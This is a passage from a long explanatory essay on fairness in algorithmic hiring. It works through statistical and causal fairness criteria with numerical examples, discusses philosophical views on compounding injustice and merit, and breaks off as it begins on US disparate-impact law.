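*Calibration* applies to scores. Suppose the software estimates that credential holders have a 0.8 chance of doing well and everyone else has a 0.3 chance. Both estimates are correct in both groups, so the scores are calibrated. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) explains that calibration allows unequal outcomes to the extent that the groups' recorded performance differs. Calibration therefore relies on those records being accurate.

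### Why the verdicts diverge

A simple identity links three of the criteria:

precision = share of applicants who are able × selection rate among the able ÷ overall selection rate

This is 0.55 × 0.64 ÷ 0.50, or 0.70, for group A and 0.45 × 0.52 ÷ 0.38, or 0.62, for group B. If the groups differ in the share who are able, at least one of the other three quantities must also differ, so no rule that advances any able applicants can satisfy demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal precision together.

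Even an employer who could predict perfectly which applicants were able, and advanced all of them and nobody else, would select 55% of group A and 45% of group B. That would satisfy equal opportunity and equal precision but not demographic parity, though the impact ratio of 0.82 would exceed the four-fifths threshold.

An imperfect predictor also cannot be calibrated and satisfy equalized odds unless the groups have the same share of good outcomes, according to proofs cited in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017). This is why the scores in the example can be exactly calibrated in both groups while able applicants from group B still advance less often than those from group A. Calibration also doesn't guarantee equal precision among the applicants selected. Credential holders make up 80% of those who advance from group A and 63%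 of those who advance from group B, so the average chance of doing well differs between the two.

Changing the selection rule to meet one fairness criterion usually violates another. To satisfy equal opportunity, the employer could advance all of group B's credential holders and 22% of the group's other applicants. Then 64% of able applicants would advance in each group, and the impact ratio would rise to 0.91. But 100% of credential holders would advance in group B, compared with 80% in group A. The employer would also have to use each applicant's group in its decisions, which is direct discrimination as defined here.

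Hardt and colleagues propose this sort of adjustment, with a different cut-off for each group, as a last resort when the decision maker can't get better data. A test that identified more of the able people who lack the credential would also narrow the gap, and the employer wouldn't need to know anyone's group to use it. Hardt and colleagues argue that their criterion gives employers a reason to look for such a test, because under it poor prediction hurts the employer rather than the able people who are overlooked.

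They object to demographic parity for two reasons. First, an employer can satisfy it carelessly. If the employer kept its rule for group A and picked 500 people from group B by lottery, both groups would advance at 50%, but only 45% of those chosen from group B would be able to do the job. Second, it rules out the perfect employer described above.

Meeting a fairness criterion can also be expensive. Hardt and colleagues applied several criteria to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, assuming that a loan was worth making only if the borrower had at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. A lender with one cut-off for everyone would earn 99.3% of the maximum profit, compared with 92.8% under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds, and 69.8% under demographic parity. In hiring, the cost would depend on how well the employer could predict performance and how far the groups differed.

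### Two assumptions about ability

Whether a qualification gap reflects a gap in ability depends partly on how ability is measured. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) distinguish what a decision maker wants to know (the *construct space*) from what it can record (the *observed space*). In one of their examples, an employer wants to know how well an applicant understands the job but records years of experience.

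Friedler and colleagues describe two assumptions about how recorded features relate to ability. The first, "what you see is what you get," is that the features reflect ability closely. An employer who accepts this can be fair by treating people with similar records similarly. The second, "we're all equal," is that the groups have essentially the same distribution of ability, so any large difference in their records comes from how the records were made. In that case, equal selection rates correct the distortion in the records.

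Either assumption can cause harm if it is wrong. An employer that trusts the records when the groups are equally able passes over good applicants from the group whose records look worse. If ability does differ but the records exaggerate the difference, equal selection rates put the more able group at a disadvantage.

Performance data may not settle which assumption is right. Suppose the employer gives all 2,000 applicants a trial, and supervisors give good ratings to 80% of credential holders and 30% of the others in both groups. If the ratings are accurate, 55% of group A and 45% of group B are able. But it may be that 55% of each group is able, and supervisors overlook 100 of group B's 550 able workers. If they overlook the same proportion of able workers with the credential as without it, the two situations produce identical records.

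The criteria give different answers in the two cases. If the ratings are accurate, 62% of the people who advance from group B are able, compared with 70% from group A. If supervisors are overlooking good workers, the figure for group B is 75% (286 of 380). An auditor would suspect a lower bar for group B in the first case and a higher one in the second. The selection rate among able applicants from group B happens to be 52% in both cases.

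*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) makes the same point about reoffending. Uneven policing distorts the records, and analysts usually can't measure the true rate, so they have to make an assumption about it. Employers can sometimes measure performance more accurately by having observers check individual tasks, as in the military study. But even a good measure of present performance doesn't show what people could have done with better schooling.

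Friedler and colleagues allow two readings of "we're all equal". In the first, the groups have equal ability. In the second, they differ in ability, but the decision maker should treat them as equal because the difference was outside the groups' control. Friedler and colleagues combine the two readings because the mathematics is the same. Hertweck and colleagues think this hides an important distinction, so they separate equal ability now from equal potential at birth. They use *measurement bias* for a distortion in the records and *life's bias* for the unequal development of people's potential.

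The skilled bookkeeper without a diploma, described earlier, suffers from measurement bias, which a better test would correct. The bookkeeper whose school taught little mathematics has suffered from life's bias, and a better test would only confirm the lack of skill. Equal opportunity can address measurement bias if the employer measures ability well, but it doesn't address life's bias because it compares only people who can already do the job.

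An employer may also care about an applicant's ability now or later. Friedler and colleagues describe a college that could select for achievement at the time of application or for innate potential. Similarly, a firm that needs a bookkeeper on Monday has reason to look at present skill, while one with a three-year training scheme could give more weight to potential.

### Criteria that depend on causes

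Accurate records of ability still wouldn't show why a score differs between groups. Hardt and colleagues prove this with two constructed cases. In the first, a score combines a relevant record, such as an applicant's financial activity, with something that only reveals the applicant's group, such as a great-great-grandfather's profession. In the second, the score uses only income, which directly affects whether someone repays a loan. The joint distribution of group, score and repayment is the same in both cases, so any test that uses only those three variables must give the same result for both scores, although only the first seems to involve profiling.

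Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) argue in *Causal Fairness Analysis* that statistical measures alone cannot distinguish the mechanisms behind a disparity, even with unlimited data of the same kind. To distinguish them, an auditor needs assumptions about what causes what.

Counterfactual fairness (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) requires that a person's chances would be the same if that person had belonged to another group. The comparison includes everything that group membership would have changed, such as schooling and first jobs. A matched-résumé audit can't test for this because it holds those qualifications fixed.

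Suppose that earlier treatment caused the whole credential gap in the example, and that everyone in group B who holds the credential would also have earned it as a member of group A. Then 200 of group B's 700 applicants without the credential would have earned it as members of group A. Their chance of advancing would have been 80% instead of 20%, so the rule is unfair by this criterion.

The criterion counts any effect of group membership as unfair, including an effect on career preferences that nobody regards as unjust. It doesn't count differences caused by a confounder, such as the grandparents' emigration in the earlier example. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) notes that causal definitions of fairness permit such differences. Kusner and colleagues say that an auditor can add such confounders to the list of protected attributes. If the list includes race, for instance,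 it should also include the mother's race.

Hiring based on actual job performance can also violate counterfactual fairness. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a bank that knows exactly who will default. If prejudiced employers have kept members of one group out of work, those people may default more often, and basing loans on who will default would pass on the effect of that prejudice. An employer who judges ability perfectly and advances 55% of group A and 45% of group B would also be unfair by this criterion if group membership caused the difference in ability.

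Ignoring group membership doesn't guarantee counterfactual fairness, and sometimes prevents it. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers tend to prefer them. People of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. A formula that uses only the car's colour overcharges that group, but in a simple linear model, adding race to the formula corrects this. Hiring software could make the same mistake by penalising a résumé entry that signals a weakness in one group but is only a custom in another.

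### The cost of removing every effect

Counterfactual fairness can leave an employer with very little information it can use to compare applicants. This can happen when the employer knows only each applicant's group and whether the applicant has the credential, assuming again that everyone in group B who has it would also have earned it in group A.

1. Group B's credential holders would hold it in group A too, so holders in both groups must advance at the same rate, h.
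2. Group A's applicants without the credential would lack it in group B too, so non-holders in both groups must advance at the same rate, n.
3. Of group A's 500 holders, 200 would not have had the credential in group B. As members of group B, the 500 would have advanced at an average rate of 0.6h + 0.4n. This has to equal h, which is possible only if h = n.

The employer must therefore give everyone the same chance, whether or not they have the credential. If it still has room for 880 people, a lottery will advance 440 from each group. About 440 of the 880 will be able, compared with 584 under the original rule.

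In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) prove that one prominent causal criterion requires a college to admit every applicant with equal probability. They also prove that the causal criteria they study almost always lead to admissions policies that are worse for everyone who values both academic preparation and diversity, or values one and is neutral about the other.

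The lottery is an example. An employer could instead advance 450 people from group B and 430 from group A, taking credential holders first in each group. This would advance more able people (about 629) and more people from group B than the lottery would, so someone who wanted either or both would prefer it. But it favours group B among people with the same credentials, so anyone who objects to direct discrimination has a reason to reject it.

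This criticism is about consequences, and some supporters of a causal criterion may accept worse outcomes for the sake of a fair procedure. Employers also usually know more about an applicant than one credential. Kusner and colleagues suggest basing decisions on traits that group membership did not affect, and using a causal model to estimate any that are hidden. The results then depend on the model, and Makhlouf and colleagues explain that the available data don't always determine the answer to a counterfactual question.

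### Allowing some paths

*Path-specific fairness* is less demanding, because it forbids the effects of group membership along some causal paths and allows them along others. Nilforoshan and colleagues illustrate it with an admissions test. Race affects a student's educational opportunities, and better opportunities can raise the test score either by preparing the student for college or only by coaching them for the test. A college could decide that the effect through preparation is legitimate and the effect through coaching is not. Yu and colleagues' audit used the same idea to separate credentials from names and addresses.

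Kilbertus and colleagues simplify the choice by labelling variables instead of whole paths. A *resolving variable* is one that group membership influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory, such as department choice in their example of Berkeley admissions. A decision shows *unresolved discrimination* if group membership affects it along any path that doesn't pass through a resolving variable.

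In the hiring example, the only path runs from group membership through earlier treatment to the credential and then to the decision. The rule passes if the credential or the earlier treatment is labeled a resolving variable, and fails otherwise.

Several of the earlier criteria have similar causal versions under this scheme. If there are no resolving variables, group membership must not affect the decision at all, which resembles demographic parity. If true job performance is the only resolving variable, the requirement resembles equalized odds. The causal versions don't match the originals exactly, because two variables can be associated without one causing the other.

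Kilbertus and colleagues call this a sceptical approach because it treats every path as suspect until someone justifies it. Their benevolent approach allows every path unless it passes through a variable labelled a proxy. The rule in the example uses no names, so it passes under the benevolent approach unless someone labels the credential a proxy. The difference matters most for résumé entries that nobody has considered. For example, using a two-year break from work would count against the employer under the sceptical approach but be acceptable under the benevolent one.

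Kilbertus and colleagues prove that even when everyone agrees which variables are resolving, no criterion based only on observed associations can determine in general whether the best available predictor has unresolved discrimination. The auditor also needs to know how the data arose.

### Weak and strong business necessity

Auditors who accept a credential still have to decide how much inequality it may justify. *Mind the Gap* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) shows that a cut-off can turn a tiny difference in scores into a huge difference in decisions. Suppose that recruiters hired 49% of women and 51% of men in the past, and that software trained on their decisions has no information about applicants except their gender. It will give every woman a score of 0.49 and every man 0.51. With a cut-off of 0.5, it will select every man and no women, so a gap of two percentage points becomes a gap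 of 100.

They therefore divide the gap in decisions along each path into two parts:

gap in decisions = gap in scores + gap added by the cut-off

Under suitable assumptions, the gap in the best possible scores equals the gap in the outcome that the software predicts. Plečko and Bareinboim then define three standards for a path:

- If the path is not a business necessity, both parts must be zero.
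- Under *weak business necessity*, the gap in scores may match the gap in real outcomes, but the cut-off may add nothing.
- Under *strong business necessity*, the gap in scores must still match real outcomes, but the cut-off may add any amount.

In the hiring example, credential holders score 0.8 and everyone else scores 0.3, so the average score is 0.55 in group A and 0.45 in group B, a gap of 10 points. A cut-off of 0.5 advances every holder and nobody else, so the selection rates are 50% and 30%, and the gap grows to 20 points. Strong business necessity permits this increase, but weak business necessity doesn't. The milder rule, which advances 80% of holders and 20% of others, produces a gap of 12 points, still more than the 10 that weak business necessity allows.

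The weak standard reflects a reasonable concern that an employer may be justified in using a credential but not in treating it as decisive. But the standard measures gaps in percentage points, which is a problem when an employer selects few people. If there is room for only 10% of applicants, a 10-point gap means advancing 15% of group A and 5% of group B, an impact ratio of one third, and the employer would violate the standard by selecting the two groups at more equal rates.

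Both standards also take the predicted outcome as given. Suppose the software predicts whether past recruiters would have hired someone, and those recruiters hired 80% of credential holders and 20% of others. The gap in "real outcomes" is then 12 points, but only 10 of those points correspond to a difference in ability. A rule that reproduces the full gap still satisfies the weak standard. Plečko and Bareinboim take the term "business necessity" from US discrimination law, but meeting their formal definition doesn't show that an employer needs the credential.

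### Someone has to choose

None of these methods can identify the acceptable paths by itself. The auditing procedure in *Mind the Gap* takes a list of them as input. When Plečko and Bareinboim apply it to scores that predict reoffending, they imagine that a court has already supplied the list. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* likewise describes the unfair paths as specified by the user, and credits causal language with making such value judgments more explicit.

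The simpler criteria require the same kind of choice, though less obviously. An auditor who compares people with equal credentials must decide which credentials to count. One who compares able applicants must decide what counts as doing the job well, and whether a gap in ability caused by bad schools justifies a gap in hiring. An auditor who uses demographic parity avoids these decisions only by counting every gap in selection rates as unfair, whatever its cause.

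Suppose an auditor somehow learned that refusals by earlier employers caused 15 points of the 20-point credential gap, and that different career preferences caused the other five. The rule's weight on the credential is 0.6, so refusals account for nine points of the 12-point gap in selection and preferences for three. Someone who objects only to the refusals would call nine points unfair. Someone who thinks the preferences also came from unequal treatment would call all 12 unfair, and someone who thinks an employer may use a relevant credential regardless of how people got it would call none of them unfair.

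## Should an employer answer for disadvantages it did not cause?

Someone can accept that earlier mistreatment caused a qualification gap and still deny that an employer has to do anything about it. In *Indirect Discrimination*, a chapter of *Faces of Inequality* (2020), the philosopher Sophia Moreau distinguishes bearing the burden of putting a disadvantage right from deserving blame for it. Parents may have to pay for a window their child broke even if nobody blames them. Similarly, an employer could owe some effort or money without having done anything wrong.

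### Three applicants for one job

Suppose a firm needs one bookkeeper. Claire went to a well-funded school, holds a bookkeeping diploma and would score 70 out of 100 on an accurate bookkeeping test. Dana and Maria went to a school that the state unjustly underfunded. Dana earned the diploma, but the course had no trained teacher, and she would score 60. Maria couldn't get a place on the course and learned the trade in her family's shop. She would score 70 but has no diploma.

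The same injustice made Dana less able to do the job and left Maria just as able but without a diploma to prove it. A firm that requires the diploma will never consider Maria, while one that tests everyone will rank her level with Claire and put Dana last.

### Jobs for the best qualified

Many people think an employer should hire whoever can do the job best and leave unequal schooling to the government. Philosophers call the minimal version of this view *formal equality of opportunity*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity*, the least demanding forms rule out only legal barriers and coercion, while more demanding ones also rule out nepotism and direct discrimination. A *meritocratic* version adds that the best-qualified applicant should get the job.

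One argument for this view is that a single standard gives Claire and Dana the same consideration and gets customers the better bookkeeper. Another is that the government is better placed to act than the firm. The firm knows little about what happened in anyone's classroom, and with one vacancy it can help only one of the school's former pupils. The government can help all of them, including those who will never apply for an office job, and can share the cost among taxpayers. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, similarly treats the fairness of selection procedures that use software as separate from distributive justice.

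This division of labour is less attractive when the government doesn't do its part. Dana needs a job now, and better funding for her old school would come too late for her. Formal equality is also compatible with great privilege. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a hypothetical communist society that reserves its privileges for party members and chooses the members by competitive examination. The society meets the formal standard if the examination selects the people best qualified for membership.

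Some philosophers therefore make the merit principle conditional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one such view about university admissions, on which selecting the best-qualified candidates is appropriate only if everyone had a relevantly equal chance to become qualified. But this condition doesn't settle who should get the place if chances were unequal. Holding a lottery and preferring Dana would each need a separate defence.

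The merit view supports rejecting Dana but not Maria, who would do the job as well as Claire, so by that view the diploma requirement is a mistake. How hard the firm must try to avoid that mistake depends on why merit matters. If it matters because the job should be done well, the firm can rely on the diploma and hire Claire, who is as good as Maria. But if it matters because every applicant should have a fair chance to compete, the firm has a reason to test Maria, even though it would gain nothing by hiring her instead.

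### Equal talent and equal effort

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls argued that open competition isn't enough. Under his principle of *fair equality of opportunity*, people with the same talent and willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever their social background. If Claire, Dana and Maria were equally gifted and motivated as children, then by this principle their society has failed two of them, regardless of who gets the job.

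Rawls meant the principle for a society's main institutions, such as its schools and tax system, so it doesn't determine whom a firm should hire. The principle applies equally to Dana and Maria, because both had worse prospects than Claire for the same reason. A defender of merit could accept this and still hire Claire. The principle is also hard to apply, because nobody can observe talent apart from upbringing. Rawls conceded that even willingness to make an effort depends partly on family and social circumstances.

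The economist John Roemer proposed a way around that difficulty in *Equality of Opportunity* (1998). He sorts people into *types*, groups of people who share the same circumstances beyond their control, and measures effort by a person's rank within the type. If pupils at a bad school study less because the teaching is poor, this doesn't lower their measured effort, because they are compared only with others of their type. Opportunities are equal when people at the same rank in different types do equally well.

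Suppose each school had five pupils who went into bookkeeping, with these test scores.

| Rank within school | Well-funded school | Underfunded school |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 70 (Maria) |
| 2 | 80 | 60 (Dana) |
| 3 | 70 (Claire) | 50 |
| 4 | 65 | 45 |
| 5 | 55 | 35 |

Claire scored 10 points higher than Dana on the test. But Claire came third in her school and Dana came second in hers, so by Roemer's measure Dana made the greater effort and ranks ahead. Dana's counterpart at the well-funded school is the pupil who scored 80. Maria ranks ahead of both Claire and Dana, though she could compete with Claire without this method because their test scores are equal.

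The ranking depends on assuming that the whole difference between the two columns comes from circumstances. If the well-funded school admitted only pupils who had already become good at mathematics through hard work, the ranking would penalise Claire for having diligent classmates. The ranking also depends on which circumstances count. If Claire spent her school years caring for a sick parent, she belongs in a different type and might come first in it. If enough circumstances counted, every type would contain one person, so everyone would rank first.

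Engineers have tried something similar with hiring data. He, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment*, describe a proposal to divide applicants by group and put each feature on a common scale within each group. They warn that this can leave disparities inside a group untouched. For instance, a wealthy member of a poor group would get the same adjustment as everyone else in it.

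A high rank also doesn't make Dana's accounts any more accurate. Roemer did not propose to fill every job this way. He thought patients' interests favoured choosing the most skilled surgeons.

### Requirements that many employers share

In *Bottlenecks* (2014), the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin looks at the routes open to people over a lifetime rather than comparing how much people like Dana and Claire deserve. A *bottleneck* is a narrow place through which people must pass to reach a wide range of valuable goals. A requirement is a more severe bottleneck if many employers use it and if they treat it as a strict condition rather than a point in someone's favour. Fishkin also asks how well the requirement serves a legitimate purpose.

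If only one firm in a city requires the diploma, Maria can apply to the others, but if they all require it, she can't work as a bookkeeper, however good she is. The requirement is then severe, and in her case it is a poor test of skill. Shared software could produce the same result without any agreement between employers, so the repeated rejections in the pymetrics data matter under this theory regardless of their effect on particular groups.

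Dana's obstacle is different because bookkeepers need arithmetic, so firms have good reason to require it even if all of them do. Fishkin's approach would favour giving Dana another chance to learn it, perhaps through evening classes or a trainee post, so that what her school failed to teach her by 18 doesn't decide the rest of her career.

A firm might argue that it controls only its own requirement and can't be responsible for what other firms do. This is a good defense against blame but a weaker reason not to help, because a common requirement loosens only when individual firms change theirs. Fishkin's theory is better at explaining why Maria's situation is bad than at explaining which firm should change its requirement first.

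### Compounding an injustice

Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, asks whether an injustice someone has suffered should affect how others treat that person now. This is separate from whether the employer owes compensation or should work for better schools, because an employer that has done its share of both still has to decide how to treat each applicant.

Hellman argues that everyone has a moral reason not to compound an injustice. An actor compounds an injustice by treating it, or its immediate effects, as a reason to act, and thereby making the harm worse or more entrenched. Her first example is a life insurer that charges a woman more because she is a victim of domestic abuse and therefore more likely to die. The insurer didn't commit the abuse, but by basing the price on it, the insurer adds a financial loss to the harm she has already suffered.

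Hellman's hiring example closely resembles Dana's case. Aliyah attended a substandard school because of an unjust distribution of resources and lacks the skills many employers want. An employer that rejects her for lacking those skills may know nothing about the school. Hellman still thinks the employer bears some responsibility for deepening the injustice, because it chooses its criteria and how much weight to give them, though she thinks the state bears more.

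Hellman distinguishes injustice that makes data inaccurate, as in Maria's case, from injustice that appears in accurate data, as in Dana's. Hertweck and colleagues make a similar distinction between measurement bias and life's bias. Hellman expects the first problem to shrink as data collection improves, which would leave the second as the main one.

Collecting more data may not keep an employer from relying on measures that discrimination has affected. Hellman imagines a lender that stops relying on income because racial discrimination has lowered the pay of many Black applicants. It switches to credit history, health and marital status, but discrimination may have affected those as well. An employer that replaced test scores with past salaries or job titles could face the same problem.

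Other reasons can outweigh the one Hellman describes. For example, it is permissible to leave an abusive partner who was once a victim of abuse, even though leaving adds to the harm the partner has suffered. Hellman accepts that in hiring, this reason may matter only for applicants whose skills are just below those of their competitors.

A small allowance would change selection rates only slightly. As with the earlier cut-off for years of experience, a gap of half a standard deviation means about 31% of group B pass when 50% of group A do. If unjust schooling caused the gap and the employer credits everyone in group B with an extra tenth of a standard deviation, group B's pass rate rises to 34% and the impact ratio from 0.62 to 0.69.

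The employer also rarely knows why a particular applicant lacks a qualification. Hellman replies that people have to act on the best evidence they have, and that the reason not to reject the applicant weakens as injustice becomes a less likely cause. In the earlier example, 700 of group B's 1,000 applicants lacked a credential, and 200 of those would have held it without earlier mistreatment. If the employer knows only that an applicant is from group B and lacks the credential, the chance that rejecting her for lacking it compounds an injustice is 200 ÷ 700, or about 29%.

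### Does the history matter?

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, shares Hellman's unease about these decisions but doubts her explanation. He mainly objects that an employer selecting on skill isn't using anyone's past mistreatment. A bookkeeping test would be just as useful if every school were excellent. The employer cares about errors in the accounts, and the history of Dana's school plays no part in its reasons.

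Eidelson illustrates this with a state that tests prisoners' personalities before granting early release. One prisoner fails the test because child abuse has made him more prone to violence. In Eidelson's view, the state owes him what it owes any other prisoner who is equally badly off, equally responsible for his situation and equally dangerous. The test would be relevant even if no one had ever suffered abuse.

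Eidelson also uses one of Hellman's examples against her. An entrepreneur opens a shop near a competitor that is struggling after a robbery. Hellman thinks this compounds the injustice only if the robbery or its effects are a reason for opening the shop. Eidelson asks about a company that always opens shops where demand is unmet, and opens one here because the robbery left demand unmet. He argues that making an exception for the robbed shopkeeper would be charity, and probably not the best use of it. He sees no moral difference between this company and an employer that always hires on skill.

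Eidelson offers two explanations for why the insurer's conduct seems wrong. The first is that the victim is already badly off through no fault of her own, and there is a general reason not to add to the burdens of such people. The second is that an insurer that treats abuse as one more variable may appear to accept the abuse. He tests the second explanation on a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa who has suffered little racial injustice but loses an opportunity because of a generalisation about Black candidates. The decision doesn't worsen an earlier wrong to her, yet he finds it troubling in the same way.

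Eidelson reports that Hellman stands by her principle and thinks her intuitions and his may differ. One way to test those intuitions is to imagine that a flood rather than the state had ruined Dana's school. Anyone who thinks the firm would have just as much reason to help her is probably responding to how badly off she is. Hellman is open to the idea that people should also avoid compounding misfortune, though she is more confident about injustice. Accepting that idea would bring her closer to her critics.

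Hellman's principle would still differ from a concern for the badly off, because it depends on why an applicant is less qualified. Suppose another applicant is as badly off as Dana because a former employer cheated him of his wages, but his arithmetic is poor because he skipped lessons at a good school. Turning him down for his arithmetic doesn't extend the harm of the cheating, so Hellman's principle doesn't help him. A concern for the badly off applies equally to him and Dana, unless his skipped lessons count against him.

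Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, also traces much of the principle's appeal to what he calls the proportionality duty. Holm and Lippert-Rasmussen (2023), in *Discrimination, Fairness, and the Use of Algorithms*, describe it as a duty not to place disproportionate disadvantages on a group that injustice has already disadvantaged. If an employer meets this duty and isn't disrespectful, Lippert-Rasmussen sees nothing further wrong in compounding an injustice. The duty gives employers a reason to consider the total burden their decisions place on a group, without tracing the cause of each applicant's weaknesses.

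### The harm of a lasting pattern

Eidelson's own reason for departing from merit is to prevent future harm. He calls an inequality *patterned* if it follows a socially important identity such as race or sex, and argues that patterned inequalities do more harm than equally large ones that aren't patterned. If employers learn that members of a group tend to have fewer skills, they may use group membership as a shortcut, which gives its members less reason to acquire skills. People also find jobs through friends and neighbours, so members of a group with few good jobs have fewer contacts who can help them. And when the public looks down on a group, it is less likely to see the group's problems as worth solving.

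Hiring the best applicants can prolong the pattern even if the employer identifies them perfectly. Imperfect prediction makes this worse, because able people from a disadvantaged group tend to look less promising on paper. In the earlier example, group B made up 45% of the 1,000 applicants who could do the job well. But an employer that picked the 800 applicants most likely to do well would hire exactly the credential holders, and only 37.5% of them belonged to group B.

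This theory and Hellman's can favour different people. If Dana belongs to a group that is doing well overall, hiring her does nothing to change a racial pattern, although her school treated her unjustly. Hiring the wealthy immigrant does help change such a pattern, although the immigrant suffered no such injustice. Eidelson also objects to needless height requirements that keep women out of jobs such as prison guard. Hellman's principle doesn't cover these requirements, because injustice didn't make women shorter.

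Eidelson accepts that, under this theory, a rejected applicant has no special complaint of her own. She has a claim to help because helping her would improve the pattern. Someone who thinks that Dana herself has a grievance against the firm will find this unsatisfying. The theory also depends on results. Eidelson describes a bank that relaxes its lending rules to make more loans to Black borrowers, many of whom then default and end up worse off. If that set back the effort to reduce inequality, his argument would favour the original rules. Similarly, if the firm hired Dana without training her and then dismissed her for her mistakes, it might reinforce the stereotype it hoped to weaken.

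Others doubt that group patterns are the right thing to judge. In *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that a disadvantage in obtaining one benefit, such as a job, isn't unjust if the overall distribution of benefits and burdens is just. He adds that justice concerns individuals, while group averages hide who within a group gains or loses. Finally, he argues that treating all indirect discrimination as unjust would require strict equality, which invites the *levelling-down* objection. For example, an employer that selects 50% of group A and 38% of group B could equalise the rates by rejecting another 120 of group A's 1,000 applicants, which would leave nobody in group B better off.

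These arguments count against treating unequal selection rates as unjust in themselves. They are weaker against Eidelson, who is concerned with how the pattern affects individuals. The first is also a weak defense for employers in a society whose overall distribution is unjust, as in the example of the two schools.

### What job seekers object to

Online discussions about work, like philosophers' intuitions, are evidence of what people find unfair. In one study, He and colleagues examined posts from 2019 to 2023 on r/jobs, a Reddit careers forum with 1.6 million members. They trained a classifier on 1,000 hand-labelled posts, and it marked 28,567 of 216,441 posts (13.2%) as expressing concerns about fairness in hiring. They then analysed 870 posts in detail, stopping when further posts raised no new kinds of concern.

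One of the four themes they found was the misreading of qualifications. Job seekers complained that education, work history and references reflect social advantage, and that some are poor indicators of whether a person can do the job. One had a degree from a poorer country and felt that employers dismissed it, although it met Western standards. Another worried about explaining a short stay at a bad workplace. A member of a racial minority feared that employers would hold false criminal charges against them, although a court had dismissed the charges.

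The examples that He and colleagues give under this theme are much closer to Maria's case than to Dana's. The posters say that employers are misjudging their skills, not that employers should hire them despite weaker skills. This suggests that job seekers object more readily to having their skills judged unfairly than to being selected on real ability, though they may just be reluctant to describe themselves as less able.

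The posts can't show how common these views are, because the forum's users chose to write there and people who were hired easily have less reason to complain. They also don't show that employers behaved as the posters believed, since an employer may have rejected the foreign graduate for some other reason. Even if nearly everyone shared a complaint, they could be wrong about what fairness requires.

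He and colleagues suggest that employers let applicants explain unusual records in their own words and request a human review, though they recognise that some applicants might abuse this. An explanation would help Maria, because it would give the firm a reason to test her. It would help Dana less, because the firm would learn why she scored 60 but would still have to decide whether the reason should matter.

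### Where the views agree and who pays

On all of these views, there is something wrong with rejecting Maria for lacking a diploma when she can do the job as well as Claire. A defender of merit would say that the firm has misjudged her, and Fishkin would say that it has helped to close off a career. Hellman would add that it has extended the harm of an unjust school, and Eidelson that it may prolong a harmful pattern. They can all support replacing the diploma requirement with a good test of skill, which people complaining on r/jobs also seem to want.

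The remaining disagreement about Maria is over the cost of testing applicants. If a test costs $30 per applicant and 300 people apply, testing them all costs $9,000 to fill one post. A small firm might reasonably test only a few of those without diplomas. It would then miss some people like Maria, and a defender of merit who cares mainly about filling the job well could accept that.

The views differ on Dana's case because hiring her costs the firm money even when it knows everything about her. Suppose a bookkeeper who scores 70 makes three mistakes per 1,000 entries and one who scores 60 makes four. Over 20,000 entries a year, Dana would make 80 mistakes and Claire 60. If each mistake costs $25 to correct, Dana costs the firm an extra $500 a year. Hellman's reason could plausibly outweigh that, especially if a short course would close the gap. If the 20,000 entries were doses of medicine,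 hardly anyone would accept 20 more mistakes to avoid compounding an injustice, because patients would suffer the harm.

Competition can make even a small cost hard for one firm to bear alone. Hellman gives the example of an insurer that stops charging abuse victims more. It has to raise its other prices and may lose customers to rivals, so she suggests that a law binding all insurers may be necessary. The same argument applies to employers when the cost is large enough to affect their prices. It also partly supports the formal view, since it implies that some costs are too large for one firm and should be shared through public policy.

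Hiring Dana may also not be the best way to spend the money. Eidelson points out that the people who are worst off usually lack even the borderline qualifications needed to benefit from a more generous hiring rule. Someone who cared only about helping them might prefer the firm to hire Claire and give the $500 to Dana's old school. This is a serious objection to using jobs as a form of aid. It is weaker against Hellman, who is concerned with what the firm itself does to Dana, and weaker if the firm would otherwise keep the $500.

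Claire's loss is harder to share. The firm can spread $500 over its customers, but it has only one job to give, and Claire did not cause the state of Dana's school. She might say she earned the job through her work. Roemer's comparison weakens this claim, because Claire's school accounts for part of her score. But she did work for that score, and nobody suggests she should have studied less.

Claire has a stronger claim if the firm advertised that the job would go to the highest scorer. Breaking that promise would wrong her, although the firm could avoid this by announcing a different rule beforehand. Eidelson uses "merit" to mean whatever attributes serve a position's purpose. On that definition, Claire can insist that the firm apply its criteria honestly, but not that it choose criteria that suit her. She could fairly reply that a firm shouldn't stretch the purpose of a bookkeeping job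 to include repairing the school system.

Claire may have faced hardship too. An allowance for Dana's group displaces applicants who would otherwise have just made the cut, and they are unlikely to be the most privileged in the pool. A policy based only on schools or race could take the job from someone whose life has been harder than Dana's. Eidelson acknowledges that laws aimed at group patterns give no similar help to other people who are just as badly off.

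Because tests are imperfect, the strength of Claire's complaint also depends on how sure the firm is that she is better. If each score has a standard error of five points and the firm knows nothing else about the two applicants, a 10-point lead makes it about 92% likely that Claire is the better bookkeeper, while a two-point lead makes it about 61% likely. With the smaller lead, the firm and its customers would expect to lose very little by hiring Dana, and Claire would lose a job to which she had only a slightly better claim.

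## What does the law require when groups differ in qualifications?

US law requires employers to justify a selection rule that has unequal effects, but it does not require them to select equal shares of every group. The main statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Lawyers call intentional discrimination *disparate treatment* and unjustified unequal effects *disparate impact*. Roughly, a matched-résumé audit tests for disparate treatment and an outcome audit tests for disparate impact.

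### Three steps in an American court

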